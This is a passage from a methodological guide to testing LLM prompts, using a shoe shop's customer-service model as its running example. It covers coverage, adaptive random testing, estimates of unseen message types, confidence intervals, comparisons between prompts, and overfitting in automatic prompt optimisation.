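All of this evidence is about tests of code that a model wrote from a prompt. The model writes the program once, and the tests then run on it. The shop's model instead rereads its prompt for every message and writes a new reply. Tambon and colleagues leave uses other than code generation to future work.

To apply the method, the shop would pair each message with an expected reply. For a customer who fell when her heel snapped, the expected reply is the code for a member of staff. Extra attention on the injury rule, but not on the rule about sale items, should make that pairing less surprising. Researchers would have to show that this happens reliably by comparing the results with experts' judgments about which rules each message tests.

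Coverage is harder to check for rules that apply to every reply. A two-sentence answer about opening hours obeys the four-sentence limit, so the method might count the limit as covered even though the message hardly tests it. A useful measure would have to count the message containing six questions but not the one about opening hours. It would also have to work for examples with no single correct reply, and use a threshold that doesn't need retuning for every prompt.

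Above all, filling the gaps would have to expose more bad replies than adding the same number of messages in a simpler way, such as asking a model for one difficult message per rule. Until somebody tests this, the shop is better off with the table of five rules, which takes a few minutes to fill in. An automatic measure would be more useful for a prompt with 200 rules and 1,000 examples.

### Spreading examples apart

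The developer may have far more possible inputs than anyone can check, such as 1,000 synthetic messages and time to grade 40 replies. *Adaptive random testing* is a way to choose them without naming any features or rules. A blog post by khaledea, *Evaluating LLM prompts using Adaptive Random Testing*, shows the method on a prompt that counts the letter "r" in a piece of text. The program draws a few candidates at random, finds how far each is from its nearest neighbour among the inputs already tried, and runs the candidate for which that distance is greatest. In symbols, it picks

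$$\arg\max_{c \in C}\; \min_{t \in T}\; d(c,t),$$

where $C$ is the set of candidates, $T$ the inputs already tried and $d$ a measure of distance. It repeats this until the prompt fails. The post demonstrates a failure but doesn't test whether random selection would have found one just as quickly.

The result depends on how distance is measured. The post uses *edit distance*, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose the shop has already tried "Where is my order?" and the candidates are "Where is my other boot?" and "Has my parcel been sent yet?" The boot question is seven edits away, while the parcel question is at least ten because it is ten characters longer. The program would therefore choose the parcel question, even though it asks more or less the same thing as the one already tried and the boot question raises a different problem,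 an incomplete delivery.

The post is based on *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025). The researchers compared several ways of ordering test inputs, using 46 prompt templates from public collections with existing inputs and known answers. They scored each ordering from 0 to 100, with higher scores when failures turn up earlier. A random order scores about 50.

The best version of adaptive testing used *compression distance*. This measure compresses two texts together, as a zip file does, and treats them as similar if that saves a lot of space. This version raised the average score by 7.24%, from about 50 to 53.5. Versions that compared sentence embeddings or pairs of neighbouring characters or words were not reliably better than random.

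The average hides large differences between tasks. Compression distance scored 83 on following a series of directions, compared with 48 for random order. But it scored 36 on one set of logic puzzles, compared with 50 for random order, and it did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Embeddings did badly at counting objects but well at sorting encyclopedia entries and Amazon reviews. Customers' messages are probably more like reviews than directions, but the developer can't be sure which distance will work until the prompt has produced some failures to test them on.

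Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the prompt had passed. The program can then choose several inputs close to a known failure, which can help a developer see a pattern. The gain was small, about 1% on average for compression distance. Another method, *test set diameter*, uses compression to measure the variety of a whole set at once. It improved the score by 7.0%, but took 1,648 seconds to choose 500 of 1,000 inputs, compared with 67 for adaptive testing.

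The chosen inputs also produced more varied outputs, with 9.5% more distinct words when the inputs were chosen by compression distance. This variety could help a developer who is still working out what a good reply looks like, since people often develop grading criteria by reading outputs.

Sorokin and colleagues used distance to guide a program that changes and recombines the features of requests that came close to failing. The program favours new requests that are far from the failures it has already found. Without this preference, the search kept finding similar failures, and equal-sized samples of them covered an average of 72% of the failure types on the five systems tested. Adding the preference, along with regular additions of distant new requests, raised coverage to 78%, the same as random selection. On the open-source navigation assistant, however, this search found about twice as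 many failures as random selection.

For the shop, a random draw from the 1,000 synthetic messages is a reasonable starting point. Adaptive testing is worth trying if many of the messages are near-copies. Either way, the pass rate on the chosen messages does not predict how well the prompt will work in use.

### Uses that nobody imagined

A customer might receive an email, supposedly from the shop, asking for her card number, then paste it into the message box and ask whether it is genuine. The developer's list of topics doesn't include suspicious emails, so the lack of an example leaves no box empty. The prompt has no rule about them, so checking that every rule has an example won't reveal the gap either. If no message in the pool of 1,000 resembles hers, the program can't choose one, even if it looks for distant candidates. The shop's examples could therefore pass all three checks without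 showing how the model would answer her.

Each check finds gaps only relative to something the developer already has, such as a list of topics or the rules in the prompt, and the score depends on how many items that contains. A developer who lists three topics instead of ten will reach 100% sooner, and removing a rule from the prompt can raise the coverage score. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list behind it, and comparing the figures for two products means very little.

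Several checks help somewhat because they miss different things. The table of rules doesn't reveal the problem of boots worn indoors, since the returns rule already has an example. A list of features that included the shoes' condition might reveal it. But the same person often writes the features, the prompt and the request for synthetic messages, and is likely to forget the same customers each time.

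People outside the development team forget different kinds of messages than the developer does. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a Singapore-run testing pilot, warns that nobody has the right test data ready and stresses the need for human experts at every stage. Someone who has answered the shop's phones would probably think of the suspicious email. But outside testers still have to imagine being customers, and if the developer asks them to "test our returns assistant", most will write about returns. They should do better if the developer gives them a pair of boots, an order confirmation and a problem, and lets them decide what to ask.

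A small pilot with real customers goes further, because they write for their own reasons. The practitioners whom Lee and Kahng interviewed said their early releases often resembled extended beta tests. The shop can run such a test deliberately and with less risk. For two weeks, the model drafts replies to a random selection of incoming emails, and a staff member reads each draft before sending it.

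The pilot also tests the developer's list of topics. If 14 of 200 messages fit none of them, the list missed about 7% of what customers wrote. Each of those messages can supply a new topic, a new rule or a starting point for more synthetic examples. Staff should also look at the other 186, because a message can fit a listed topic and still raise a new question, as the message about the boots did.

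Two weeks of emails won't include everything. If one message in 1,000 mentions an injury, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one, and a pilot in March won't include questions about Christmas gifts. The developer can estimate from the sample how much remains unseen, but not what it is. So the injury messages still have to come from the table of rules. The prompt also needs an instruction for messages that fit none of its rules, such as to pass them to a member of staff. The developer can test that instruction before launch with the pasted email and a few other messages that have nothing to do with shoes.

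## How many examples are enough

A pilot with 200 customers' emails can give the shop a wrong score for two reasons. The emails may come from a skewed source, for example if only customers with an account can take part. Or the source may be fine, but the developer may have drawn an unusually easy 200 by chance. A larger pilot reduces the error from chance but not the error from a skewed source.

Prompt A passes 70% of the complaints that the shop's developer invented but only 30% of real ones. On 20 invented complaints, its score will usually be within 20 points of 70%. On 2,000, it will usually be within 2 points, and the developer will be very sure of a figure that is 40 points too high. Sample-size calculations are therefore useful only for examples drawn at random from the inputs that matter.

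### The chance of missing a kind

Suppose 1% of the shop's messages are about gift cards. Each random message has a 99% chance of being about something else, so the chance that 50 of them include no gift cards is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times. In general, $n$ random examples contain none of a kind with share $p$ with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of traffic | None in 50 | None in 100 | None in 300 | None in 1,000 |
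|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

A random sample of 300 messages will probably include any given kind that makes up 1% of the log, but if the shop has ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is about 40%. One gift-card message is also very little evidence of how well the prompt handles gift cards in general. The developer would need to draw about 2,000 random messages to get 20 about gift cards, so searching the log is quicker for any kind they already know about.

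### Estimating what is still unseen

The formula is no help with kinds that nobody has listed, because their shares are unknown. There is a way to estimate their combined share, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The developer draws a random sample, sorts it into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

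$$\text{share of traffic in unseen kinds} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen once}}{n}.$$

If six kinds occur once among 200 messages, about 3% of traffic belongs to kinds the developer hasn't seen.

This works because a message whose kind occurs only once in the sample would have been new if the other 199 had been collected first. Six of the 200 messages are like that, so 3% is a sensible guess at the chance that message 201 will be of a new kind.

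Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, model this problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn and estimating the chance that the next ball has a new colour. The draws must be independent. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it describes a sample with one ball fewer, but this bias quickly becomes negligible with larger samples. Chance error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the sample size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error between 0.608/$n$ and 0.618/$n$, which for 200 messages means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points. The error is smaller when most messages belong to a few common kinds, as the shop's do, but "a few percent" is still a safer reading than "3%".

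The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts. Treating lost and expired gift cards as separate kinds will produce more kinds that occur once, and so a larger unseen share.

### Reading until nothing new appears

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise developers to read at least 100 records of real sessions and to continue until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. Qualitative researchers call this point *theoretical saturation*. Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to check whether they have reached it, counting kinds of failure instead of kinds of message.

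Suppose the developer reads prompt A's replies to 100 random messages. Sixteen are bad, in nine different ways, and four of those ways occur only once. About 4% of future replies will then be bad in a way the developer hasn't seen yet, which is a quarter of the 16% that will be bad in total. So 100 messages were not enough here, even if the last dozen replies showed nothing new.

A run of messages with nothing new also puts an upper limit on the share of traffic still unseen. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) uses the *rule of three* to estimate this limit. If a share $p$ of traffic were still unseen, the chance of $n$ messages in a row without any of it would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 150 messages with nothing new, the developer can be 95% confident that the unseen share is below 2%. After 20, it could still be as high as 14%.

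Vatsa and Eiers checked the rule on a simulated telephone company's help desk. Their software reduced each conversation to a few facts, such as the customer's problem and which checks remained, and counted the distinct combinations. It found 69 in 1,721 conversations, with none new in the last 179. By the rule, fewer than 1.7% of conversations would have a new combination, and in later tests 2 of 965 (0.2%) did. However, language models played the customers, and real people may vary more. The 95% confidence level is only approximate if the developer checks after every message and stops at the first long enough run with nothing new. The count also has to start again when the mix of messages changes.

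Both calculations need a random sample of traffic, but Husain and Shankar recommend a deliberately non-random one. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), they suggest having an AI agent group the records and pick a varied first batch. After the developer has annotated 30, the agent searches the rest for more failures like those already found. This finds faults quickly, but it biases the Good–Turing estimate. A varied batch contains too many oddities, which makes the estimate too high, while searching for known failures makes it too low and leads the developer to stop seeing new kinds of failure too early. The developer can correct for this by finishing with 100 fresh messages drawn at random. If those reveal no new kind of failure, the kinds not yet seen probably occur in less than 3% of traffic.

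### How precise a score is

Suppose prompt A passes 42 of 50 random messages, or 84%. Another 50 messages would probably give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for a score $\hat p$ on $n$ examples is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which comes to about 10 points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 94%. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

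| Examples | Margin on a score of 84% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points |
| 200 | 5 points |
| 1,300 | 2 points |
| 5,200 | 1 point |

The number of examples needed hardly depends on how many messages a company receives. Fifty random messages are about as informative for a company that receives a million a year as for one that receives 10,000.

The formula is unreliable for small test sets. If a prompt passes all 20 of its examples, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that the prompt never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test sets with known true success rates. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 examples, and less often with smaller sets.

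They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927. The usual formula calculates the spread of possible scores from the observed score. Wilson's method considers each possible true rate $\theta$, uses the spread that $\theta$ itself would produce, and keeps every $\theta$ for which

$$|\hat p-\theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate is 84% to 100% when a prompt passes 20 examples out of 20. When it passes 42 out of 50, the interval is 71% to 92%, which extends further below the 84% score than above it.

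In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated test sets of 15 to 100 examples and also chose Wilson's method for a single pass rate. He warns against *bootstrap* intervals, a popular alternative that was too narrow in nearly every setting. To compute a bootstrap interval, a program repeatedly redraws the test set from its own examples and records how much the score changes. His software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 examples.

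To check a model that grades replies, Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure and keeping 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad ones for the final test. If the grader catches 36 of 40 bad replies, its true rate of catching them could be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Forty bad replies are therefore enough to reject a useless grader, but not to distinguish a fair one from an excellent one. A check written in code always gives the same verdict on the same reply, so a simple one may need only a handful of examples. It needs one that passes and one that fails for each condition in the rule, and perhaps some awkward cases.

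### Examples that count for less than one

All these margins apply only if the examples are independent. If 50 messages come from ten customers who wrote five each, one customer who writes confusingly may cause five failures. The same happens with synthetic messages made from one template, or with a failure and the three similar inputs that Lee and Kahng's software generates from it.

For groups of $m$ examples whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

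$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. With five messages per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the shop's 50 messages are worth about 17, and the margin on 84% grows from 10 points to nearly 18. Taking one message from each of 50 customers avoids the problem. When that isn't possible, the calculation has to include the groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, even the standard correction for groups gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size.

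### Telling two prompts apart

Prompt A succeeds on 84% of the shop's traffic and prompt B on 82.5%. Suppose the developer tests each prompt on its own random sample and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Each prompt then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} \approx 9{,}700$$

examples. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The small gap in the denominator does most of the damage, because halving it would quadruple the number.

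Running both prompts on the same examples usually needs fewer. The results on 200 messages might look like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 156 | 12 |
| A fails | 9 | 23 |

Prompt A passes 168 of the 200 messages and prompt B passes 165. Testing both on the same messages prevents either prompt from looking better just because it got more of the easy ones. The two prompts get the same verdict on 179 messages, so the comparison depends on the other 21, of which only A passes 12 and only B passes 9. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about two times in three, so these results are no real evidence that prompt A is better. *McNemar's test* uses this idea, and Arawjo recommends a version of it for comparing two pass rates on a small set.

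If $u$ is the share of messages on which the verdicts differ, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,u-(p_A-p_B)^2\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

In the example, $u$ is 10.5%, the lowest value possible given the two prompts' success rates on each kind of message, and $n$ is about 3,700. If the prompts' failures within each kind were independent, $u$ would be 26.7% and $n$ about 9,300, hardly better than using separate samples. The saving therefore depends on how often the prompts fail on the same messages.

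*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. For most tests, the difference between two models' scores was about as uncertain as one model's score. With that much uncertainty, the shop would need about 4,700 messages, roughly half as many as with separate samples. Two versions of one prompt running on the same model may well agree more often than two different models do, which would lower the number further.

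Few teams will grade thousands of replies to settle a difference of 1.5 points. Large differences take far fewer examples to detect. On complaints, where prompt B leads by 45 points, about 16 examples per prompt would be enough, even if each prompt were tested on a separate sample. A developer can therefore learn in an afternoon that prompt B handles complaints better, but may never learn from a test set which prompt is better overall. It then makes sense to treat the overall scores as a tie and choose based on how much harm each kind of error does. These sample sizes apply to comparing two prompts. Picking the best of many makes it more likely that the winner came first by luck.

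### Running the same examples again

Some of the variation in a score comes from the model and would occur even if the examples never changed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that most companies' model APIs either give developers no control over randomness or don't keep results identical when the hardware changes. Vatsa and Eiers saw small differences between runs even with randomness turned off. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), 13 researchers told Reif, Yang and colleagues that when they revised a prompt, they couldn't tell whether a change in the outputs came from the new wording or from chance. They often generated five to ten outputs to get a rough sense of the variation.

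How much do repeated runs improve a score? Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this with 16 models on 99 programming problems, using two prompts and running each problem five times per prompt. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variation between problems in the chance of success, and $\mu$ the average variation between runs of the same problem. With $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the score is

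$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\mu}{R}\right).$$

Running each problem more times shrinks only the second term, while adding problems shrinks both. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed or failed all five times, so repetition had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. If the shop's prompt behaved like the typical model, running its 50 messages an unlimited number of times would reduce the margin from 10.2 points to 8.8. Running 100 messages once would reduce it to 7.2.

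Counting 50 messages run five times as 250 examples gives a margin of error of 4.5 points, when the real margin for new messages is about 9. Zhou and colleagues found that the same mistake had understated the margin in their own data by a factor of about two. After correcting it, they couldn't distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking.

Repeated runs can still be good value, because a run is often much cheaper than a new example. If an example costs $c_p$ to prepare and a run costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs as

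$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu\,c_p}{\sigma^2 c_g}}.$$

Given the variation Zhou and colleagues measured, a shop that spends £1 preparing each message and 1p on each automatically graded run should run each message about five times. If staff grade every reply at 50p each, one run is best. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low, so more runs would be worthwhile if replies were more random. Two or three runs are enough to measure how much a particular prompt's replies vary.

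Repetition helps far more in a comparison. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them:

| Method of comparing two models | Difference needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Overall scores, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, one answer each | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

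Comparing two models problem by problem removes most of the variation in difficulty, since both face the same problems. Most of what remains is variation between runs, which averaging can remove. This explains why Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs helped little when measuring a single score, while Wang found that it helped a lot when comparing models. The benefit was larger for two models trained from the same starting point, perhaps the closest case to two versions of a prompt. For those models, the error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the error from single runs, and Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total error to about a quarter.

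### Choosing a small subset well

The shop may have 10,000 messages on file but time to grade only 50 replies. A random 50 might contain ten complaints or only one, and because prompt A handles complaints so badly, that difference alone would change its score. *Stratified sampling* fixes the number of each kind of message in advance. The developer sorts the messages by kind and draws at random within each, taking 30 about order status, 15 about refunds and 5 complaints to match each kind's share of the traffic. This reduces the margin on prompt A's score from 10.2 points to 8.7, the same margin the developer would get from grading 69 random replies.

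Taking more examples from the kinds where results are least predictable reduces the margin a little further. Prompt A nearly always succeeds on order status, so results for those messages are easy to predict. A split of 22, 20 and 8, weighted back to the true shares, brings the margin down to 8.2 points. These methods don't work well if the kinds have little to do with success, so sorting messages by the day of the week would probably gain nothing.

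When nobody has sorted the messages by kind, groups of similar messages can be used instead. Husain and Shankar's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025) recommends sampling from each group in proportion to its size, with extra examples from small groups to catch unusual cases.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, developed a more elaborate method called IPOMP. They wanted to help programs that rewrite a prompt over many rounds and score each candidate on a small set of examples, usually a random one. IPOMP chooses 20 examples in this way:

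1. It converts every example in the larger set into an embedding and groups the embeddings into five clusters.
2. It draws ten examples at random from the clusters, in proportion to their size.
3. It adds ten more by repeatedly taking the two examples that are furthest apart in meaning, to include cases at the edges.
4. After each round of rewriting, it looks for examples on which the model's confidence in its answers rises and falls almost identically from prompt to prompt (a correlation above 0.9). It replaces half of these near-duplicates with examples that are as different from them as possible.

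The last step catches redundancy that isn't visible in the text. If two different-looking messages produce the same verdict on every prompt, the second adds nothing to the comparison. In one test, the first round of replacements reduced the share of redundant examples from 19% to 10%.

Dong and colleagues tested IPOMP with three prompt-rewriting programs on five tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, and on LIAR, a set of political statements for detecting fake news. They compared it with five other ways of choosing examples. The best of these, anchor points, requires first running the model on the larger set with ten prompts. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting prompts.

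| Data and model | Random examples | Anchor points | IPOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, GPT-3.5 | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| BIG-bench, GPT-4o-mini | 70.4% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| LIAR, GPT-3.5 | 74.2% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| LIAR, GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 80.7% | 83.3% |

IPOMP beat anchor points by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points, which the researchers report as relative gains of 1.6% to 3.1%. Its results also varied at least 50% less between repeated attempts. On BIG-bench with GPT-3.5, accuracy was about two points lower either without the replacements or when they started from a random set, so both halves of the method contributed. Choosing the examples added less than 1% to the running time of a test in that same setting.

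Accuracy improved as the set grew from 5 to 20 examples and then levelled off, so the researchers suggest that 20 may be the best compromise between cost and results. That number is meant for guiding a program that rewrites prompts, which only needs to move towards better prompts on average. But if a single prompt scores 84% on 20 random examples, the margin of error is 16 points.

An IPOMP set is a poor basis for a forecast. Half of its examples are extreme, and each round of replacements makes the set more unusual. The developer can't easily reweight the set to match the traffic, because nobody knows each example's chance of selection. Scores from different rounds also come from different sets. The tests used older models and tasks with a few fixed answers, such as "true" or "false", for which the model's confidence is easy to record. The shop's written replies have no such confidence figure.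 The developer could use pass rates over several runs instead, but Dong and colleagues didn't test that.

No selection method can add what the larger set lacks. If the shop's 10,000 messages are all in English, every subset of them will be too. Likewise, even an ideal subset of the generated Warsaw questions would have made the search look far better than it was on the students' own questions.

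## How a prompt comes to fit its test examples too closely

When a program rewrites a prompt many times using the same 20 examples as a guide, the winning version's score on those examples will usually overstate its quality. The same can happen when a developer edits a prompt by hand. A prompt has *overfitted* when its score on the examples used to revise it has risen by more than its quality on new inputs.

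People worried early on about overfitting in hand-written prompts. Dingler cites a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which people without expertise in prompting revised opportunistically and judged prompts by isolated outputs, and their improvements didn't accumulate. Dingler goes further and calls interactive prompting "manual overfitting", because the prompt's author has no held-out examples to check the wording on.

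Half of that claim is true by definition, since a developer with no held-out examples can't tell whether a prompt has overfitted. That doesn't mean it has. If the shop's developer sees a reply that invents a refund date and edits the prompt to forbid such promises, the edit will probably improve replies to many other customers. Dingler argues the point without measuring it, which would require scoring hand-tuned prompts before and after editing, on both the visible examples and fresh ones. Most of the measurements below come from programs that rewrite prompts automatically, and their results are mixed.

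### Narrow rules, lucky winners and the wrong source

Suppose prompt A mishandles the message about the green boots, and the developer adds a narrow rule for that one example: "If a customer says her boots pinch, send a returns label." The test message now passes. But the rule doesn't help a customer with a tight jacket, and a customer whose boots began to pinch after six months of hiking gets a label she shouldn't have.

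A prompt can fit its test examples too closely by chance. When a developer tries 20 wordings on the same 40 messages and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that wording's lead comes from happening to suit those 40 messages.

The prompt can also fit test examples that differ from what real users write. Suppose the shop's customers write angry complaints about two orders at once, but the developer invents 200 polite complaints, each about a single order, and improves the prompt until it handles them well. Every edit may be a real improvement for the invented complaints without helping the prompt handle the customers' complaints.

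A held-out set from the same source exposes narrow rules and prompts that won by luck, because neither the rules nor the luck carries over to fresh messages, but it doesn't expose a wrong source. If the developer sets aside 60 of the 200 invented complaints, the prompt will do well on those 60 too. Likewise, in Kucia and Gawlik's study in Warsaw, held-out generated questions, however many there were, would have confirmed a success rate that the search didn't reach on students' questions.

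### The luckiest of 20 prompts

Luck alone can produce an impressive winner. Suppose the developer has 20 versions of a prompt, each of which truly succeeds on 80% of messages, and tests each version on its own 25 random messages. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08,$$

or 8 points. For the best of $N$ equally good prompts, each with true success rate $p$ and $n$ examples, a common approximation to the expected score is

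$$p + c_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_N$ is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of $N$ random draws exceeds the mean, on average. For 20 draws it is about 1.87, so the best version should score about 95%. The exact answer is 93.5%, a little lower because scores can't go above 100%. On 25 fresh messages, the same version should score 80%. A developer who saw that fall might search the wording for a fault, but the prompt was never better than the other 19.

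More examples shrink the effect, and so does trying fewer versions:

| Versions tried, each truly 80% right | Expected best score, 25 examples each | Expected best score, 100 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 85% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 87% |

Developers usually run every version on the same messages, which weakens the effect. A message that all 20 versions fail lowers every score equally, so only messages on which the verdicts differ can separate the versions. If the verdicts of any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the second term in the formula is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Prompts A and B got the same verdict on 179 of 200 messages, a correlation of about 0.62. With 20 versions that similar, the expected best score falls from about 95% to 89%. Versions that differ by one sentence will often agree more than that. The shared messages may still be unusually easy for every version,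 but that would inflate the score even if the developer had tried only one.

Keeping the top scorer is still sensible, because some versions really are better than others. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 80%, and chance adds a standard deviation of 8. Then only

$$\frac{4^2}{4^2+8^2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

of a version's lead over the average is likely to be real. One that passes 24 of 25 messages, or 96%, probably has a true success rate of about 83%. The developer should keep it and ignore the 96%.

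### Gains on development and held-out examples

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured how much of the gain from a prompt-rewriting program remains on held-out examples. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts, and two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, carried them out. In each of up to three rounds, GPT-5 received the current prompt's successes and failures and proposed a new version. In most runs, the program kept the version that scored best on a development set. The researchers used a separate test set only to score the original and final prompts.

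In the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the development examples and 5.2 on the held-out ones. About two thirds of the gain was therefore real, but individual runs varied a great deal:

| Task and model | Gain on development examples | Gain on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 (25 examples) | +2.0 (49) |
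| Recognising hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 (25) | −2.0 (49) |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 (32) | −3.3 (30) |
| Following format rules, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 (14) | +23.8 (42) |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 (30) | +26.3 (38) |

The hearsay task asks whether a statement counts as hearsay under American rules of evidence. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 19 correct answers out of 25 to 24 on the development set, and from 35 out of 49 to 36 on the test set. The gain was 18 points larger on the development set, but with sets this small the difference could be due to chance, and two of the differences in the table go the other way.

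The researchers' other hearsay runs make chance a less likely explanation. They ran the later rounds ten more times with GPT-4o-mini, in two groups of five, and GPT-5 received different feedback in each group. Development accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points in one group and 2.4 in the other, while test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7. All ten runs started from the same first rewrite, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

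A prompt can score much higher on a test when the model rewriting it sees the test examples. In a separate check on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud used an earlier version of their program and 64 test examples. With those examples withheld, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When GPT-5 received them as feedback while rewriting the prompt, accuracy on them reached 95.3%. The higher figure measures how well GPT-5 can write a prompt for 64 questions it has already seen.

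Copying doesn't explain the gaps in the main runs. The researchers searched the final prompts for any eight-word sequence that also appeared in the benchmark data. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts and only generic phrases in the other three. This search would have missed a paraphrased example. The program also kept the best of at most three rewrites, so luck could inflate the best score less than it would with 20.

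### Two prompts tied on 24 examples

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same problem. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each with different instructions, debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. Ji had a model rewrite the instructions in several ways. Two of the rewritten versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out examples, the original scored 53.33%, while one of these versions scored higher, at 59.17%, and the other scored lower, at 50.83%.

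The problem is mostly too few examples, although Ji describes it as overfitting. The margin of error on 16 out of 24 is about 19 percentage points, so there was no reason to expect those examples to distinguish the two versions.

The better version's lead over the original is also less certain than it looks, because it was the best of seven revisions that Ji tested on the 120 examples, and any of them could have scored well by luck. If Ji had tested only one revision, the probability of such a lead arising by chance would be 1.6%. A standard correction for testing seven multiplies this to about 11%. The version did gain 5 points on a second set of 120 examples, which suggests that some of the improvement is real. But running the original prompt again sometimes changed its score by about 3.3 points, more than half of the apparent gain.

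### Memorised answers that earned nothing

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate narrow rules from luck. It studies a system that searches a collection of articles and writes reports with citations. The score, from 0 to 1, combines whether the answer is right with how well the cited pages support it. A program called GEPA improved the system's two prompts by having a model read records of the system's attempts, along with comments on what went wrong, and propose rewrites.

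The researchers divided the questions by topic, so that no article supplied questions to more than one set. They used 24 questions for rewriting the prompt, 24 development questions for choosing among versions, and 500 held-out questions for the final test. The best of seven candidates, including the original, raised the score by 0.202 on the development questions but by only 0.079 on the held-out questions. Two further runs gave gains of 0.290 and 0.147 on the development questions, and 0.130 and 0.112 on the held-out questions. All three runs improved the prompt, but the gains were smaller on the held-out questions than on the development questions.

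Nearly half the text of the winning prompts was a list of questions from the rewriting set with their answers. The researchers suspected that this list was the problem, so they tested the prompts again on those same questions, where the list should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics. The system had already been finding most of those answers without the list.

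The list could hardly have inflated the development score, because the development questions were about other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflation to the "winner's curse", meaning that the candidate that scores best on 24 noisily graded questions is partly lucky. This is plausible, since the variation they report implies a typical error of about 0.065 in a gain measured on 24 questions, and the three gaps between development and held-out gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. But they reached this explanation mainly by ruling out memorisation, and didn't repeat the search with a larger development set to see whether the gap closed.

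### Rules that work only for familiar questions

A prompt's rules can be broad enough to pass a held-out test but still too narrow to work in use. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this by tuning prompts on reasoning puzzles with three objects, then trying them on harder puzzles of the same kind with five or seven. Some puzzles involved working out the order of objects from a list of clues, and others involved finding where an object was after a series of swaps.

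Their main comparison was with TextGrad, an older program in which a model criticises the answers and uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The figures for five and seven objects are averages over four small models, and those for three objects come from another small model.

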